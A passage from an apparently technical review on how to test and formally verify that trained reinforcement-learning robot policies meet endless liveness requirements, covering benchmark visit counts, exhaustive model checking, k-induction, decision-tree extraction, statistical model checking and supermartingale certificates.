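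A harder version gives no reward until the agent has found a belt by itself and visited every place on the list. For each of the agents that read the whole task, training produced three kinds of network. Some always succeeded, some always took the same belt, and some never learned to earn any reward, for example because they stayed in the starting room. As the list grew longer, more networks fell into the last group. They behave like the robot that waits in the hall for ever, but because of a lack of reward during training rather than a small error in the values.

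A network that receives the whole task as input doesn't necessarily use all of it. In a variant of ZoneEnv, entering a purple circle removes all the green ones, so an agent that will need green later must avoid purple. StructLTL and DeepLTL, which both receive the whole task, succeeded in 92.7% and 83.6% of episodes. SemLTL also receives the whole task, but its 67.5% success rate was no better than the 70.0% of GenZ-LTL, which receives one subgoal at a time.

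Extra colours also made training harder, even when the test tasks used only the original eight. With eleven colours, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full readings lost most of their success on the arm. StructLTL's success held up until nine colours and then fell sharply. GenZ-LTL with merged readings was unaffected because its network's input doesn't identify individual colours.

### Runs that break a rule and runs that stall

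*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an agent broke a safety rule during an endless task, which Jackermeier and colleagues' cycle counts do not show. Guo and colleagues trained five networks per agent and ran each network 100 times. The table compares the share of runs with a violation on finite tasks like those in training and on "again and again" tasks with forbidden regions.

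| Agent | Letters, finite | Letters, again and again | Zones, finite | Zones, again and again | Arm, finite | Arm, again and again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| DeepLTL | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Unlike a finite task, which ends when the agent succeeds, an endless task keeps exposing the agent to danger. Guo and colleagues attribute GenZ-LTL's low rates to its hard constraint, since the other two agents avoid forbidden regions by comparing estimated values with a threshold.

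If every further stretch of the same length carried the same risk, even a violation rate of 0.04 would mean a 34% chance of at least one violation in ten stretches and a 98% chance in a hundred. But the risk may vary between runs. The simulator places the regions at random at the start of each run, so the violations could come mainly from a few difficult layouts, and a network might go much longer without one in an easy layout.

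The finite tasks also contain evidence of a different failure, in which the agent breaks no rule but never finishes. On unfamiliar formulas in the letter grid, DeepLTL succeeded in 70% of runs and broke a rule in 3%. The remaining 27% reached the limit of 75 steps without doing either. Successful runs took about 14 steps on average, so many of the unfinished ones were probably stuck or looping rather than slow. This is harder to judge in the zone environment, where successful runs took 565 steps on average. DeepLTL left 16% of its runs on unfamiliar formulas there unfinished after 1,000 steps, but some of them may just have needed more time.

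### What a visit count measures

Jackermeier and colleagues report that DeepLTL scores 540 on "eventually always" tasks in ZoneEnv and 3 on "again and again" tasks. The score counts visits to accepting states, which the automata for the two kinds of task reach at different rates, so the gap doesn't show that DeepLTL is 180 times better at the first kind. The automaton for GF office ∧ GF dock reaches its accepting state once per complete round, while the one for FG dock stays in an accepting state for as long as the robot stays at the dock. In a window of 1,000 steps, a robot that parks at the dock after 200 steps therefore scores about 800, and one that makes a delivery round every 100 steps scores 10, though both may be doing exactly what their formulas require. For GF dock alone, a parked robot would outscore one that keeps leaving and returning, although both satisfy the formula.

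The arm's results on the "eventually always" tasks in *SpecRLBench* are an exception to this pattern, with averages between 0.8 and 1.9 visits. Either the arm hardly ever held its position or the benchmark counted visits differently for these tasks.

A visit count is also hard to interpret without knowing the length of the run. Guo and colleagues give a maximum of 1,000 steps for the zone environment, but GenZ-LTL averages 8,042 visits there on "eventually always" tasks. The stated maximum for the letter grid is 75 steps, but GenZ-LTL averages almost 50 visits on tasks that require five different letters per round. The runs for endless tasks must have been much longer than these maximums, so readers cannot convert the counts into visits per step.

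Guo and colleagues average the visits only over runs without a violation, which favours agents that commit more violations. On the "again and again" tasks in the zone environment, GenZ-LTL averages 54.9 visits in these runs and DeepLTL 44.6, a lead of 23%. If runs with a violation count as zero visits, the averages fall to about 53 and 29, and GenZ-LTL's lead grows to almost 80%.

The results also depend on details of the test. When DeepLTL's designers compared it with GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL completed more rounds on all six "again and again" tasks. In later tests by Jackermeier and colleagues, GCRL-LTL completed more rounds in both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. On "eventually always" tasks in ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL stayed in place for 178 to 407 steps in the earlier comparison but scored only 19 to 60 in the later one. The two comparisons used different formulas and code, and they started counting at different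 moments. GCRL-LTL doesn't learn when to start staying put, so it committed when it first entered the target region in the earlier test, and as soon as its plan called for it in the later one.

For liveness, the main problem with a total is that it doesn't show whether the visits continue. Suppose one robot completes three rounds in 400 steps and then waits in the hall forever, while another takes 330 steps per round and keeps going. Both score 3 in a window of 1,000 steps, but only the second can satisfy the formula. Counting each half of the window separately would distinguish these two robots, but it would miss a robot that stops at step 1,001.

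### What a clean record shows

*DeepLTL* reports a success rate of 1.00 on three of its five LetterWorld tasks, over five networks with 500 episodes each. If episodes are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that all 2,500 succeed is (1 − *p*)^2500, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 0.0012. If none of the episodes failed, the chance of failure per episode is therefore at most about 0.12%, with 95% confidence.

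That bound is for the average of five networks, but a user would install only one. Each network completed 500 episodes without a failure, so the bound for a single network is 0.6%. A success rate of 0.995 also rounds to 1.00, so the published figure is compatible with twelve failures in 2,500 episodes. In that case, the bound would be about 0.8% even for the average.

These bounds apply only to the test's own distribution of starting positions and layouts, and only up to the last step of the window. Suppose a robot has a one in ten million chance of falling down the stairs at each step. It has a 78% chance of completing 2,500 episodes of 1,000 steps without a fall, but at ten steps per second it will fall after about twelve days on average. The same numbers apply if the rare event is entering a state in which the network waits forever. Getting stuck is even harder to notice than a fall, because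 a robot that gets stuck near the end of an episode may already have a normal score.

Running more episodes of the same length lowers the upper bound on the probability of failure within that many steps, but adds no direct evidence about later steps. A statistical test of liveness over an infinite run also needs an assumption about the environment, such as a known recurrence time.

### In defence of finite windows

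Real robots don't run forever. If an owner replaces a robot after a million steps, a test that covers all of those steps covers everything the owner needs. GF dock is then a convenient simplification of the real requirement, which applies only until the robot is replaced.

Users also usually want frequent visits. A robot that docks once every 350 years satisfies GF dock with probability one, but a visit count would rightly score it zero. *DeepLTL* makes this argument explicitly. Its agents discount every step, including those between accepting states, because users often prefer a policy that finishes sooner even if it is slightly less likely to satisfy the formula. The paper accepts that such a policy may not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Eventual discounting would be better suited to maximizing that probability, but it ignores delay.

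This defence works only if the window is as long as the period of use, or if the tester has good reason to think later steps resemble earlier ones. A robot that takes ten steps per second takes 864,000 in a day, or 864 windows of 1,000 steps. Even if every window carries the same independent risk, a failure chance of 0.12% per window, which 2,500 episodes without a failure can't rule out, leaves only a 35% chance of a day without failure.

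Longer tests are possible in simulation. Jackermeier and colleagues' software trains ten GenZ-LTL networks in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's chance of failure over a million steps is at most 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 runs of that length without a failure, or three billion steps in total. That is about 15 times as many steps as Jackermeier and colleagues used to train each network for the arm.

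## Checking a trained network directly

A proof about a trained network can cover every step of an endless run, which no number of simulated episodes can. Whether such a proof is feasible depends on the requirement and on the size of the environment or network.

Most verification of learned policies concerns safety. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods in a table with columns for robustness, safety and listing unsafe inputs, but none for liveness. All but three of the methods check a single network decision over a range of inputs, without modelling what happens next. A robot that waits in the hall for ever would pass such a check, because no single wait breaks a rule. The survey also covers LTL, but describes formal verification as intractable for high-dimensional or long-horizon problems once the automaton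 is added.

Liveness requirements are fairly common in robotics. For example, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTL with a robot that has to keep visiting two offices. But liveness is also harder to verify than safety in ordinary hardware. According to *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, the technique IC3 made it possible to verify safety over unbounded runs but falls short on liveness.

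### Running the network in every reachable state

In a finite environment with a known model, a tool can treat the network as a lookup table. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built such a tool. Its inputs are the trained network, an MDP written in the modelling language PRISM, and a requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which sets bounds on the probability of formulas such as F dock. The tool works as follows:

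1. It gives the initial state to the network and reads off the chosen action.
2. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. It repeats both steps for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a model checker that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe in a tutorial.

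Storm computes the probability of meeting the requirement, up to a small numerical error. Because it checks the fixed policy exhaustively, it restores the full guarantee. The case studies check whether the agent ever reaches certain states, but the method also works for GF dock, which has probability one exactly when F dock has probability one from every reachable state.

The network's size hardly affects the check, because the tool uses only the network's outputs. In *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, a network with four layers of 512 neurons chose yearly repairs for three bridges. The check took under a minute and found a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails within 20 years, although the best possible policy would reduce this to zero.

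| Task | States in the full model | States in the chain | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 seconds |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | failed after 110 minutes of building |

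The chain is often much smaller than the full model because it leaves out whatever the policy never reaches. On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the chain, which has a quarter as many transitions. The 12 × 12 grid was too large for the laptop's 8 GB of memory. A bigger computer would not extend the limit far. The agent and both obstacles each have a position, so the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. A grid 100 cells wide would have about a trillion states.

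Building the chain takes most of the time, so a slow policy makes the check slow. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used small language models as policies, with fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same action. Their largest chain had only 691 states and took 11 minutes. One model that reasons at length before answering needed more than four hours for 17 states.

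If the network chooses its actions at random, the chain has to include every action with a positive probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares this full check with one that keeps only the most likely action. For an agent climbing a wall under falling objects, the simpler check gave a collision probability of 0, but the policy's true probability was 1. The full check takes more computation because a policy that may take any action reaches far more states. In all three environments Gross and Spieker tested, the chain had as many states as the full model.

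An exhaustive check can find failures that accuracy scores do not show. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had large language models write the weights of small networks and checked the networks on models with up to 16,496 states. In one task, a taxi had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability one, because its mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. After a repair, it chose optimally in 98.4% of states, but its probability of meeting the requirement was zero. A further revision, based on feedback from the model checker, met the requirement with probability one.

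Gross also checked six networks that were certain to finish two jobs on a model with three jobs. Four were certain to finish the third job, and the other two had probability zero of finishing it. The two-job model ends when the second job is done, so the first check did not cover what the networks do afterwards. Checking that a robot keeps making deliveries forever therefore requires a model that does not end.

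The method needs discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy. If the formula requires memory, the designer can check the product MDP instead. The result also depends on how accurate the model is. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) warns that policies verified on its patient model may not transfer directly to real clinics.

### Searching for a loop that avoids the goal

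When the network's inputs are real numbers, such as speeds or distances, a tool cannot visit every state, but a solver can reason about infinitely many states at once. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, did this in a tool called whiRL. The user supplies the network, the range of each input, the possible starting states, the "good" states, and a relation T that holds between two states if the second can follow the first. A violation of liveness is then a path that leads into a loop without passing through a good state. For a chosen length *k*, the tool searches for states x₁, …, x_k such that

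- x₁ is a possible starting state,
- T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) holds for every i < k,
- no xᵢ is good, and
- x_k = xᵢ for some i < k.

If the good state is the dock, a robot that waits in the hall satisfies these conditions with *k* = 2, and one that paces between the hall and the office satisfies them with *k* = 3. To search all paths together, whiRL joins *k* copies of the network into one and adds the conditions as constraints. The Marabou solver then either finds inputs that satisfy all the constraints, which describe a concrete violation, or proves that none exist.

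If no such path of length *k* exists, a longer one still might. In a continuous environment, the robot can also miss the goal without looping. For example, a robot that halves its distance to the dock at every step never arrives and never revisits a position. Eliyahu and colleagues left such violations to future work.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, closed this gap for some systems by adding *k-induction* in whiRL 2.0. The new query drops the conditions on the starting state and the loop, and looks for any *k* consecutive states, none of which is good. If there are none, every stretch of *k* steps contains a good state, so good states keep occurring forever. Finding such a stretch does not prove a violation, because the system may never reach it, or may reach a good state one step later. The tool therefore alternates between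 this query and the search for violations, increasing *k* until the query rules out such stretches, the search finds a violation, or time runs out.

Amir and colleagues tested whiRL 2.0 on three networks that control computer systems.

| System | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data | If the connection stays excellent, eventually raise the rate | Proved with k = 2 | A few seconds |
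| Aurora | If the connection stays poor, eventually lower the rate | Proved with k = 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of a video | If downloads stay slow, lower the resolution before the video ends | Proved with k = 1, for download times of 4 to 15 seconds per segment | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM, which assigns computing resources to jobs | If no resources are free and all queued jobs are alike, wait | Refuted: it always prefers starting the second job to waiting | A few seconds |

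Only the two results for Aurora concern liveness, because a video ends and the requirement for DeepRM is about a single decision. The largest liveness proof here covers five copies of Aurora's network, each with 48 hidden neurons, for a total of 240. Each increase in *k* adds another copy, and in the worst case the solver's time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Aurora was also easier to verify because its input is its last ten measurements, nine of which carry over to the next step. This limits which states can follow each other and so reduces the search. The tool doesn't support networks that choose at random or have memory.

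The relation T may allow transitions that cannot happen. A proof is still valid in that case, but a reported violation may be spurious. T also contains no probabilities, which is a serious limitation for a robot whose environment is random. If people block the main corridor half the time, "still in the hall" is just one of the possible next states. A search for violations would then find a loop in which the corridor is blocked forever, and would reject the policy that always takes the main corridor, even though that policy satisfies GF dock with probability one.

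K-induction fails on this policy for the same reason. The corridor can be blocked *k* times in a row for any *k*. A k-induction proof establishes a deadline, which GF dock does not require. For example, a proof with k = 2 shows that Aurora can never miss two consecutive chances to raise its rate while the connection is excellent.

### Replacing the network with something simpler

Another option is to train a simpler policy to imitate the network, and check that one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use decision trees, which choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the ball left of the paddle?". Their algorithm, VIPER, needs the trained network and its estimates of how good each action is. It works in rounds:

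1. It runs the current policy, which is the network itself in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. It records the network's choice in every state visited and adds these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. It trains a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.

After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best.

In a simplified version of the video game Pong, a decision tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it never loses. They had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which implies that it keeps returning forever. The proof covers real-valued positions and speeds because the game's physics and the tree's choices are both piecewise linear, so a solver can handle all cases together.

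The first verification attempt produced a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. This failure did not occur with the original network. The proof succeeded after the researchers either corrected the tree or lengthened the paddle, and each check took less than five seconds. Nobody had verified the network itself, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead.

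A larger tree, with 769 nodes, played the real Atari Pong perfectly, but its guarantee was weaker. Without a model of the game, the researchers could only verify that small changes to the input would not alter the tree's action in selected states. Another tree, which had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, had just three nodes, but the proof covered only ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

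The general bound on how much worse the simpler policy can be does not help over an endless run. In the paper's theory, the total loss of reward equals the average loss per step multiplied by the length T of the task. Suppose the corridor is always free, the robot has 1,000 steps to reach the dock, and docking is worth one unit. By the network's estimates, waiting in the hall costs nothing until the last chance to leave, because the network would still dock in time. A tree that always waits therefore has an average loss of only 0.001 per step, but never docks. (The bound is also for a related algorithm, since the standard method for training decision trees doesn't satisfy its assumptions.)

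In a 2022 paper, Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez proposed replacing the environment as well. They used recorded runs of a trained policy to learn a finite model of the environment and a simpler policy that acts in it, which a model checker can examine together. They tested the method on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The user can use samples to estimate the errors in the model's predicted rewards and next states. These errors give a bound on how far the model's discounted values are from the real ones.

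A simplified version shows how such a bound works. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts rewards correctly, and its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε in total. Let D be the largest difference between a value in the model and the true value. One step adds at most ε to the difference already present, and discounting shrinks the sum, so

D ≤ γ(ε + D), which gives D ≤ γε / (1 − γ).

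With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, discounted values differ by less than 0.01. Without discounting, the errors keep adding up. The probability that the real run departs from the model within N steps can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This bound is 63% for 10,000 steps and approaches 100% as N grows.

Checking a learned model can also wrongly show that a property holds with probability one. Suppose a neural network supplies the model's transition probabilities and never outputs exactly zero. Every state in the model can then reach every other, so GF dock has probability one in the model even if the real robot waits in the hall forever. Treating very small probabilities as zero would avoid this, but it could also remove a rare fall into the stairwell from the model.

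### Judging endless runs from samples

*Statistical model checking* runs the policy many times in a simulator, checks whether each run met the requirement, and estimates the probability of meeting it from the share that did. It does not need a list of states or access to the network's weights. For "dock within 200 steps", no run needs to last longer than 200 steps. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states.

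For GF dock, no run ever gives such an answer by itself. Przemysław Daca and colleagues found a way around this in 2016 for Markov chains whose smallest nonzero transition probability is at least a known number p_min. Their method watches each run for signs that it has entered a bottom component:

1. When a run keeps returning to the same set of states without leaving it, the method treats the set as a candidate.
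2. It counts the visits to each state in the set. As in the method of Ashok and colleagues, the chance of missing a way out in *k* visits to each state is at most (1 − p_min)^k.
3. Once this chance is small enough, it ends the run and checks whether the candidate contains an accepting state.

If a run produces several candidates, the method requires more visits for each new one, which keeps the total risk of error within the chosen limit.

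For the delivery robot on its original floor, p_min can be 0.09, and 49 visits bring the risk for one candidate below 1%. A robot that waits in the office fails the test after 49 steps, while one that travels back and forth between the hall and the dock passes after about 150 steps. Larger components take longer. If a component has 1,000 states and p_min is 0.01, each state needs 459 visits, so a single run takes at least 459,000 steps.

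Without p_min or a similar bound, such as the ε-recurrence time, the test has no valid stopping point, because a rare transition may not have happened yet, as with the two lifts.

A neural network that chooses actions at random makes testing harder, because the probability of a transition includes the probability of the action that causes it. If the robot leaves the office with probability 0.000001 at each step and otherwise waits, the method needs about 4.6 million visits before it can treat the office as a trap with less than a 1% risk of error. The tester can at least read the probability of leaving from the network's output.

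The method also has to recognise when the robot is in the same state again. If the state includes camera images, or the network has a memory that changes at every step, the same state may never recur exactly, and the method then finds no candidate. The tester could group similar states, but one group might contain a position from which the network drives the robot to the dock and another where it leaves the robot waiting for ever.

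## Certificates that prove progress

An exhaustive check needs a list of states, and the sampling test for endless runs has to recognise when a state repeats. A proof needs neither if it uses a *certificate*, a function that gives every state a number that keeps falling until the robot docks. Checking a certificate means comparing the numbers before and after a single step, for all states at once, without following any run to its end.

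### Counting down to the dock

Suppose the robot is *x* metres from the dock in a straight corridor and moves half a metre closer at every step. The function W(x) = x never goes below zero and falls by 0.5 per step, so a robot that starts 30 metres away arrives after 60 steps. W is a *ranking function*, which computer scientists use to prove that programs finish. One line of algebra proves that the robot arrives from any of the infinitely many positions in the corridor.

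W has to fall by at least a fixed ε > 0, which excludes the robot that halves its distance to the dock at every step and never arrives. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares ranking functions with *Lyapunov functions*, which engineers use to prove that a system converges to an equilibrium. The halving robot has a Lyapunov function, because it keeps getting closer to the dock, but it has no ranking function.

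For GF dock, the countdown has to restart after each visit, so W may rise when the robot leaves the dock. Chance requires another change. If people block the main corridor half the time, no function can fall at every step, because a blocked robot is still in the hall. This is why k-induction failed on the policy that always takes the main corridor. But it is enough for W to fall *on average*. A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is a *supermartingale*. For this policy, W can be the average number of steps to the dock:

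| Place | W | Expected W one step later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Hall | 2 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | −1 |
| Dock | 0 | 2 | +2 |

To see why this proves GF dock, suppose W starts at *w* and the robot reaches the dock after N steps, where N is random. Until then, W falls by at least ε per step on average, but it can't go below zero. The total expected fall is therefore at most *w*, which gives

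ε · E[N] ≤ w, so E[N] ≤ w/ε.

If N has a finite average, it is finite with probability one, which means the robot docks with probability one. When the robot leaves again, W has a new finite value and the same argument applies, so the robot docks infinitely often with probability one. The certificate also limits the average wait, here to two steps when the robot starts in the hall, but it doesn't guarantee docking within a fixed number of steps.

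A robot that waits in the office forever has no certificate, because W(office) would have to be at most W(office) − ε, and no function W can satisfy that.

### Certificates for every LTL formula

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extend this kind of proof to all LTL formulas. They translate the formula into a deterministic automaton with one or more *Streett pairs* (A, B), where A and B are sets of states. For every pair, a run must visit A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For GF dock, A contains all states and B only the dock. For FG dock, A contains all states except the dock and B is empty.

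A *Streett supermartingale* for a pair is a function W that is never negative on some set I of product states. The set I, called a *supporting invariant*, has to contain the initial state, and the process must be unable to leave it. There must also be constants ε > 0 and M > 0 such that W meets these conditions everywhere in I:

| Present state | Expected value of W one step later |
|---|---|
| in A but not in B | at most W − ε |
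| in B | at most W + M |
| in neither | at most W |

The proof uses a convergence theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund. Suppose the expected next value of a non-negative quantity is at most its present value, minus a required fall, plus a permitted rise. Then, with probability one, either the required falls have a finite sum or the permitted rises have an infinite sum. Here the required fall is ε at each visit to A outside B, and the permitted rise is M at each visit to B. So, with probability one, the process either visits A outside B only finitely often or visits B infinitely often, and in both cases it satisfies the pair.

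The supporting invariant I is used to prove the robot's safety requirement. For the policy that always takes the main corridor, I contains only the office, the hall and the dock, which proves that the robot never enters the stairwell. If the policy uses the narrow passage, I must also include the stairwell, and W would have to keep decreasing there forever.

In a small example of theirs, the state is a continuous variable *x* that starts at 100. Each step halves *x* and adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The requirement is that *x* stays at or above −1 until it settles permanently between −1 and 1. While *x* is at least 1, the function W = x + 1 falls on average by x/2, which is at least 0.5. Once *x* is below 1, all later values lie between −0.2 and 0.6, so W can be zero from then on. These inequalities prove the requirement for every possible sequence of noise.

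To find certificates automatically, the user chooses a general form, such as a linear function for each automaton state, and a solver looks for coefficients that meet the conditions. This took less than 30 seconds on each of eleven small test problems, such as random walks and the temperature of a room. In one temperature problem, the solver found the controller, the invariant and the certificate together in 28.6 seconds. When a shield already kept the temperature safe and the user supplied the invariant, it took 4.6 seconds. The method requires a formula for the expected next value of W, which is hard to obtain when a large neural network chooses the actions.

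### Probabilities below one

These certificates can prove only that a requirement holds with probability one. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles probabilities below one with two functions on the product of the system and a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.

The safety function starts at or below some η < 0 and is at least zero in every automaton state from which acceptance is impossible. As long as it is at or below zero, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and its change in one step must stay within a range of width M. The probability that it ever reaches zero is then at most exp(8ηε/M²). The liveness function works like W above, with accepting states in place of the dock, but its conditions apply only while the safety function is at or below zero. Together they prove that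 the requirement holds with probability at least

1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

The running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step. If it passes 100, it stops permanently. The walk must be at or below zero infinitely often. With x − 100 as the safety function, η is −97, ε is 0.5 and M is 3, so the probability of failure is below 10⁻¹⁸.

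The method suits systems that keep drifting away from danger. It can't certify the robot that takes the narrow passage once and then parks, although that robot succeeds with probability 0.9. The safety function has to fall at every step, and it can't fall after the robot parks because the robot's state no longer changes.

### Properties that hold without a certificate

A Streett supermartingale for GF dock implies a finite average wait, but some systems satisfy GF dock with an infinite average wait. In the endless corridor where the robot is equally likely to move towards the dock or away from it, the robot returns infinitely often with probability one, yet its average return time is infinite. This system therefore has no Streett supermartingale for GF dock, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the robot will stop docking.

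In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a coin that is fair while the gambler is solvent but biased against anyone in debt. With probability one, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. But the average time it takes a solvent gambler to go into debt is infinite, so no function can decrease by a fixed amount at every solvent step.

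They solve this by splitting the property into simpler claims that the process is certain to reach particular regions and can't leave some of them. Known certificates for reaching a region don't have to decrease by a fixed amount at each step, and they exist whenever the claim is true, at least in systems with countably many states. The combined certificate therefore exists for every LTL formula that such a system satisfies with probability one. When the probability is lower, certificates can prove bounds arbitrarily close to it.

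The theorem also requires that transition probabilities don't change over time. It would cover a robot whose position is a whole number of centimetres, but not one whose position is a real number. It doesn't provide a way to find the certificate.

### A value function as a certificate

Many reinforcement-learning programs already learn a value function, which rises as the goal gets closer. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate et al., 2026), the source of the bound on progress, proves that subtracting such a function from a constant can give a Streett supermartingale.

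For GF dock, the reward is 1 at every step the robot spends at the dock and 0 elsewhere. If V is the discounted value of the robot's *present* policy, it can't exceed C = 1/(1 − γ), the return for being at the dock at every step. The candidate certificate is

W = C − V.

The theorem assumes that, under the policy, the robot stays within a supporting invariant I, that it reaches the dock with probability one from every state in I, and that the average time this takes is at most some number H, which is the same for every state in I. W is then a valid certificate for any γ strictly between zero and one.

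The proof is short. Away from the dock there is no reward, so V(s) equals γ times the expected value one step later. The expected rise in V is therefore

E[V(s′)] − V(s) = (1 − γ) · E[V(s′)].

From *s′*, the robot needs at most H − 1 more steps on average to reach the dock, and the return it collects from the dock onward is at least 1. Because γ^t is convex in *t*, its average over random arrival times is at least its value at the mean arrival time, so E[V(s′)] is at least γ^(H−1). The expected rise in V is then at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1), and the expected fall in W is the same.

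For the policy that always takes the main corridor, γ = 0.99 gives these numbers:

| Place | V | W = 100 − V | Expected W one step later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 32.78 | 67.22 | 66.89 | −0.33 |
| Hall | 33.11 | 66.89 | 66.56 | −0.33 |
| Dock | 33.78 | 66.22 | 66.89 | +0.67 |

With H = 3, the general bound guarantees a fall of only 0.0098 here. The actual fall is about 34 times as large because the bound includes only the reward for the next visit, whereas this robot keeps returning and earns a reward each time.

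The paper gives two reward designs for other formulas. One assigns a reward of 1 in B and in every state from which the policy will never visit A or B again, and leaves C, W and the bound on the fall unchanged. However, the user has to know which states those are, and Abate and colleagues say that computing them is generally unrealistic. This problem doesn't arise if the policy was trained with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, because the requirement then has the same form as GF dock.

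The other design needs only the formula. It pays r_B in B, charges a penalty r_A in states that are in A but not in B, and discounts by γ only in states with a reward or penalty. The constant becomes C = r_B/(1 − γ). The policy must visit A at most H times on average before it reaches B, or before it stops visiting A, and the rewards must satisfy

r_B / r_A ≥ (1/γ^(H+1) − 1) / (1 − γ).

W then falls by at least r_A γ^H at each step in A outside B. With H = 7 and γ = 0.99, the ratio must be at least 8.4, and with a penalty of 1, W falls by at least 0.93 at each such step. With H = 1,000 and the same γ, the ratio must exceed two million. The lack of discounting elsewhere also brings back some of the difficulties of learning with γ = 1, and the paper does not settle the practical consequences.

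Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a slippery grid of 20 by 20 cells, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to either side with probability 1/6 each. For each of eight formulas, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability one and one that doesn't. They calculated the values exactly and checked the conditions in every reachable product state. The certificates were valid for all eight good policies and invalid for all eight bad ones, whose success probabilities ranged from 0.02 to 0.83, as computed by the model checker PRISM. The experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't show that the method scales, since PRISM can check models of this size by itself. Abate and colleagues left to future work infinite and continuous state spaces, where a network would have to estimate the values.

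### What a network's errors do to the proof

Suppose the true certificate W falls by at least *m* at each step away from the dock, and a network's version Ŵ is within *e* of it everywhere. The expected next value may be *e* too high and the present value *e* too low, so

E[Ŵ(s′)] ≤ E[W(s′)] + e ≤ W(s) − m + e ≤ Ŵ(s) − m + 2e.

If *e* is below m/2, Ŵ still falls by at least m − 2e. (Adding *e* to Ŵ everywhere keeps it from going below zero.) If *e* is above m/2, the condition can fail. In the table above, the network can be off by about 0.165, or half a percent of the value, before this can happen. An error that is the same in every state doesn't change how much Ŵ falls, because it cancels when one state's value is subtracted from another's.

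The same relative error that could make a greedy policy wait for ever can't produce a false proof here, because the conditions guarantee the property for any function that meets them. If the error breaks the condition, the check fails and there is no proof. If the robot waits in the office for ever, no network can pass the check. Abate and colleagues stress that it doesn't matter how W was obtained, or whether anyone has verified the theorem's assumptions about the policy.

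A failed check is harder to interpret. The policy may be bad, or it may be good but fail the check because the value estimates are too inaccurate. The paper leaves open how to locate and correct such errors.

The user can make the check easier by choosing a lower discount factor. Training needs a γ close to 1 so that the reward is faithful to the formula, but the certificate can use a lower γ because the policy is already fixed. At γ = 0.5, the values in the office, the hall and the dock are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, and W falls by 0.2 from the office and 0.4 from the hall. The network could then be wrong by nearly 0.1, half the value of the office, and still pass the check. A low γ doesn't help with distant goals, because the guaranteed fall shrinks with γ^(H−1), as the action gap did in the corridor.

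All this requires checking every state in I. If the tester only samples states, a single missed state in which the robot waits forever makes the conclusion wrong.

### Learning and verifying in a loop

Instead of reusing a value function, one can train a network specifically to be a certificate. Abate describes the usual procedure, called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*:

1. A learner trains the network on sampled states, with a loss that penalises violations of the certificate's conditions.
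2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and trains again. If it proves that there are none, the certificate is valid.

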